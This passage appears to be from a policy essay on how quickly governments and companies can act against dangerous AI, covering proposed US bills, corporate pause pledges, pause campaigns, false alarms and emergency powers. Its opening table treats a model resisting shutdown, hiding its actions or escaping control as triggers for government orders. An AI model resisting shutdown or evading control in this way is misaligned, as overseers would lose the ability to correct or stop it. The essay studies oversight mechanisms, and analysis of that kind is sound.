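| Trigger | Imminent risk of an incident with at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage | A model resists shutdown, hides its actions or escapes control in other listed ways, or causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage |
| Possible orders | Suspend or restrict development, release or internal use | Anything from limits on access to a full shutdown |
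| Time limit | 45 days for a provisional order, 90 for a final one, renewable only on a new finding | None reported |
| How a company can object | Fast hearing, then a federal court | Request to reconsider within 48 hours, then a federal court; the request does not suspend the order |
| Largest fine for defying an order | $10 million a day | $20 million a day |

The FRONTIER Act covers internal use, so it could reach a model the public has never heard of, but officials could not act until a catastrophe was imminent. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, supports the bill but wants the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses earlier. The Kill Switch Act has a lower threshold, but it generally excludes controlled tests, and Anadolu notes that the Hugging Face attack might not have triggered the act.

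A stricter bill, proposed in September 2025 by senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would require developers to submit their most advanced models to the Energy Department for approval before release. Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation called this "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI", according to Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025). With a veto, the government would not have to wait for an election or a new law to block a model, but the review would delay safe models as well as dangerous ones. The requirement would also not stop a company from using a model internally before submitting it.

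None of these bills has become law. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, and the House sent it to two committees the same day (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that their earlier 269-page draft would have needed as many as eight committees, so they split it into 11 bills. None of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September, and Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow".

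Senator John Hickenlooper wants a special Senate committee to handle AI in one place. Boston 25 News' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* reports that the Republican Ted Cruz said taking the subject away from the existing committees "makes no sense", though he hoped the parties would find common ground on catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act faces another obstacle because it would stop states from imposing new rules like those in SB 53 and the RAISE Act. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026) says broad federal limits on state AI laws are unlikely to pass, but adds that a major AI-enabled cyberattack could speed up legislation.

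### Tripwires in company policies

Companies can commit themselves to tripwires without waiting for Congress, but they can also withdraw those commitments. Anthropic had promised since 2023 to pause development if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities, but its new policy of February 2026 dropped that pledge. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned promises to pause, according to KQED.

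Later that year two companies reached thresholds of their own. In August OpenAI concluded that its Astra model might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself, which is the "critical" level in its safety policy. Fortune (2026) reported that the company paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security controls. It began releasing Astra to selected customers on 3 September, less than a month later. The threshold made OpenAI act before the release, although the company alone judged when its controls were good enough.

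Anthropic went ahead with its stock market listing nine days after announcing that the pace of its AI progress had doubled, a threshold the company had set itself.

Anthropic's case also shows why it is hard to set a tripwire on something nobody can measure precisely. METR estimated the speed-up at 1.97, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If the company had to act unless it could show that the speed-up was below two, this estimate would have required it to act. If it had to act only once the speed-up was clearly above two, the estimate would not have been enough. A company that wants to keep going will prefer the second rule, while an outsider worried about missing a jump will prefer the first.

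People may also change their behaviour as they approach a tripwire. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that closed its stock markets for the day after a 7% fall. The rule closed the markets twice in the first four trading days, and the regulator then suspended it, partly because investors seemed to be rushing to sell before trading stopped. AI developers approaching a limit might similarly rush to finish a training run before the limit applies, or choose tests that their model does badly on.

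### Slowing development

Slowing AI progress would give these checks more time to act without making any of them faster. In his September essay, Amodei argued for slowing down to gain an extra year or two. Besides embedded evaluators, he proposed that companies coordinate their pace and that governments cooperate internationally. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, agreed with him, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

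The table applies the formula for scheduled votes, with the same illustrative lags as before, to show how much adding one or two years to a one-year window could help.

| Window | US House elections | Annual shareholder meetings | Treaty review conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 0 | 25% | 15% |
| Two years | 29% | 100% | 35% |
| Three years | 79% | 100% | 55% |

Two extra years would give voters a good chance of changing the law in time, but founders could still outvote other shareholders, and governments could still fail to agree. Extra time and earlier warning also reinforce each other. In a two-year window, removing the three-month detection lag would raise the figure for House elections from 29% to 42%.

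These gains depend on who slows down. If a company six months ahead of its rivals pauses alone, it can delay the frontier by only about six months, because a rival then catches up. A general slowdown needs nearly every leading developer to take part, and an agreement among competitors to limit their work may break competition law unless governments allow it. A pause might also end in a sudden jump in capabilities if researchers kept finding better methods during it and companies could then apply them all at once.

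The group Irreplaceable has started a campaign to halt all frontier AI development, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, told the Associated Press that a pause would give a slow Congress time to write good laws. In a September AP-NORC poll, 64% of Americans said AI had developed too fast. Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving models until federal safeguards exist, according to Crowell & Moring.

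President Trump rejects the idea. He called the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax" and asked when the leaders of an industry had ever sought regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". He sees AI as vital to competing with other countries and to the stock market. House Speaker Mike Johnson said Congress could not rush AI legislation.

The more serious objection is the fear of falling behind, because a country that slows alone could lose its lead to one with fewer scruples about using AI to seize power. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, has called for a slower pace but not a full pause. He told Mission Local that "the genie is out of the bottle", because anyone can already download many capable models, including some from other countries. That is a strong objection to relying on an American pause, but a weaker one to slowing the largest training runs, which only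 a few companies can afford, provided that China's developers slow down too.

Delay also postpones benefits. In a message on the day of Anthropic's listing, Amodei recalled that his father had died of a disease that later became curable. He also promised that Anthropic would pace its training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, and would not give in to business or political pressure (statement printed in Hindustan Times). Outsiders cannot enforce this promise, and the company's February policy had given competition as a reason not to pause.

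### False alarms and hasty laws

A rule that makes officials act sooner will also make them act more often when nothing is wrong. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 model versions are dangerous, and a test flags 90% of the dangerous ones and 5% of the safe ones. Of the roughly 59 versions flagged, nine would be dangerous.

An alarm that stopped all of Anthropic's sales for 45 days, the length of a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act, would cost the company about $8.3 billion at its third-quarter rate. With only nine real alarms in 59, such orders would be worth their cost only if each disaster they prevented would have done more than about $54 billion of damage. That is an upper estimate, because the company could usually keep selling an older model. Still, it is a reason to start with small restrictions, as the Kill Switch Act does, rather than an immediate shutdown. Officials would also learn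 to ignore alarms after repeated false ones.

Laws passed in a hurry can last for a long time, and an expiry date helps only if legislators are willing to let the power lapse. President Bush signed the Patriot Act 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The government later relied on one of its sections to collect the phone records of millions of Americans. Congress had meant that section to expire at the end of 2005 but kept renewing it. In 2015 a court ruled that the section did not authorise the programme, and Congress ended the bulk collection.

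California made the opposite choice in 2024, when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill from Wiener that would have required outside audits and a shutdown capability. Its opponents in Congress had called the dangers hypothetical. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that signing it would have advanced state policy by about two years. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may lock in rules that don't work if they act early, or leave people unprotected if they wait. SB 53 is supposed to ease the dilemma by producing evidence for later laws, but it can't do that if incidents like the Hugging Face attack fall outside it.

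### Emergency powers that help a power grab

Powers that let officials act quickly against an AI company could also help them seize power. A president could suspend every developer except one that was loyal to him, which would give him the exclusive access to advanced AI that Forethought describes as a risk factor. He could also threaten a suspension to win a dispute, such as the Pentagon's with Anthropic over military use of Claude.

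The FRONTIER Act offers some protection against this. The commerce secretary would have to give written reasons for an order, justify it at a hearing if the company asked for one, and send every order to Congress. The orders would expire, and a court could overturn them. But the secretary serves the president, and the bill's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out lawful federal activity. The bill is therefore better suited to checking a reckless company than a government that misuses AI.

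The rules for ending an emergency power matter as much as the rules for starting it. In South Korea, a majority of the Assembly could cancel martial law at once. American presidents can keep emergency powers more easily, because Congress can end a national emergency only with a resolution that the president can veto. In 2019 both chambers voted to end the emergency that Trump had declared at the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution and the House failed to override him. An AI emergency power would be safer if Congress could cancel it without the president's consent. Because of a 1983 Supreme Court ruling, Congress would probably have to do this by setting a short expiry date that only a new vote could extend.

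### Whether democracy needs to be slow

Some political theorists think democracy works partly because it is slow. Juan Linz's *Democracy's Time Constraints* (1998) describes democracy as government for a limited time. Losers accept defeat because they will have another chance, and winners need a secure term to carry out their promises before voters judge them. On this view, if anyone could call an election at any moment, both sides would have less reason to accept the result, and governments would avoid policies whose benefits take years to appear.

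In *Liberal Democracy and the Social Acceleration of Time* (2004), William Scheuerman worried that faster economic and social life strengthens executives. Traditional liberal thought gave lawmaking to large assemblies that deliberate slowly, and quick action to a single executive. As the pace increases, assemblies struggle to keep up and hand more discretion to presidents and ministers. Scheuerman wanted to reform legislatures so that they could keep their role, rather than accept this shift.

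His argument applies directly to AI. If capability doubles every few months, legislators will be tempted to give officials broad powers and let them decide everything later. If Congress did this to stop a dangerous company, it could make a power grab easier.

Legislators can debate a rule slowly and let officials or members of parliament apply it quickly. South Koreans wrote their constitution's limits on martial law in 1987, and in 2024 the Assembly used them within three hours of the president's declaration. Members of the Montreal Protocol also agreed in advance on a faster way to tighten its limits. When they faced no emergency, both groups settled who could act, on what grounds and with what effect. This approach is the best reply to Linz and Scheuerman. It preserves most of what they valued, because the public can argue about the rule and change it before anyone uses it.

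The method works only for dangers that people can foresee when they write the rule. Legislators can reduce this problem by giving officials broader discretion, which raises Scheuerman's worry again, or by revising the rule often, which takes legislative time. California's legislators debated SB 53 for eight months in 2025, and its definition of an incident still did not cover the first major one.
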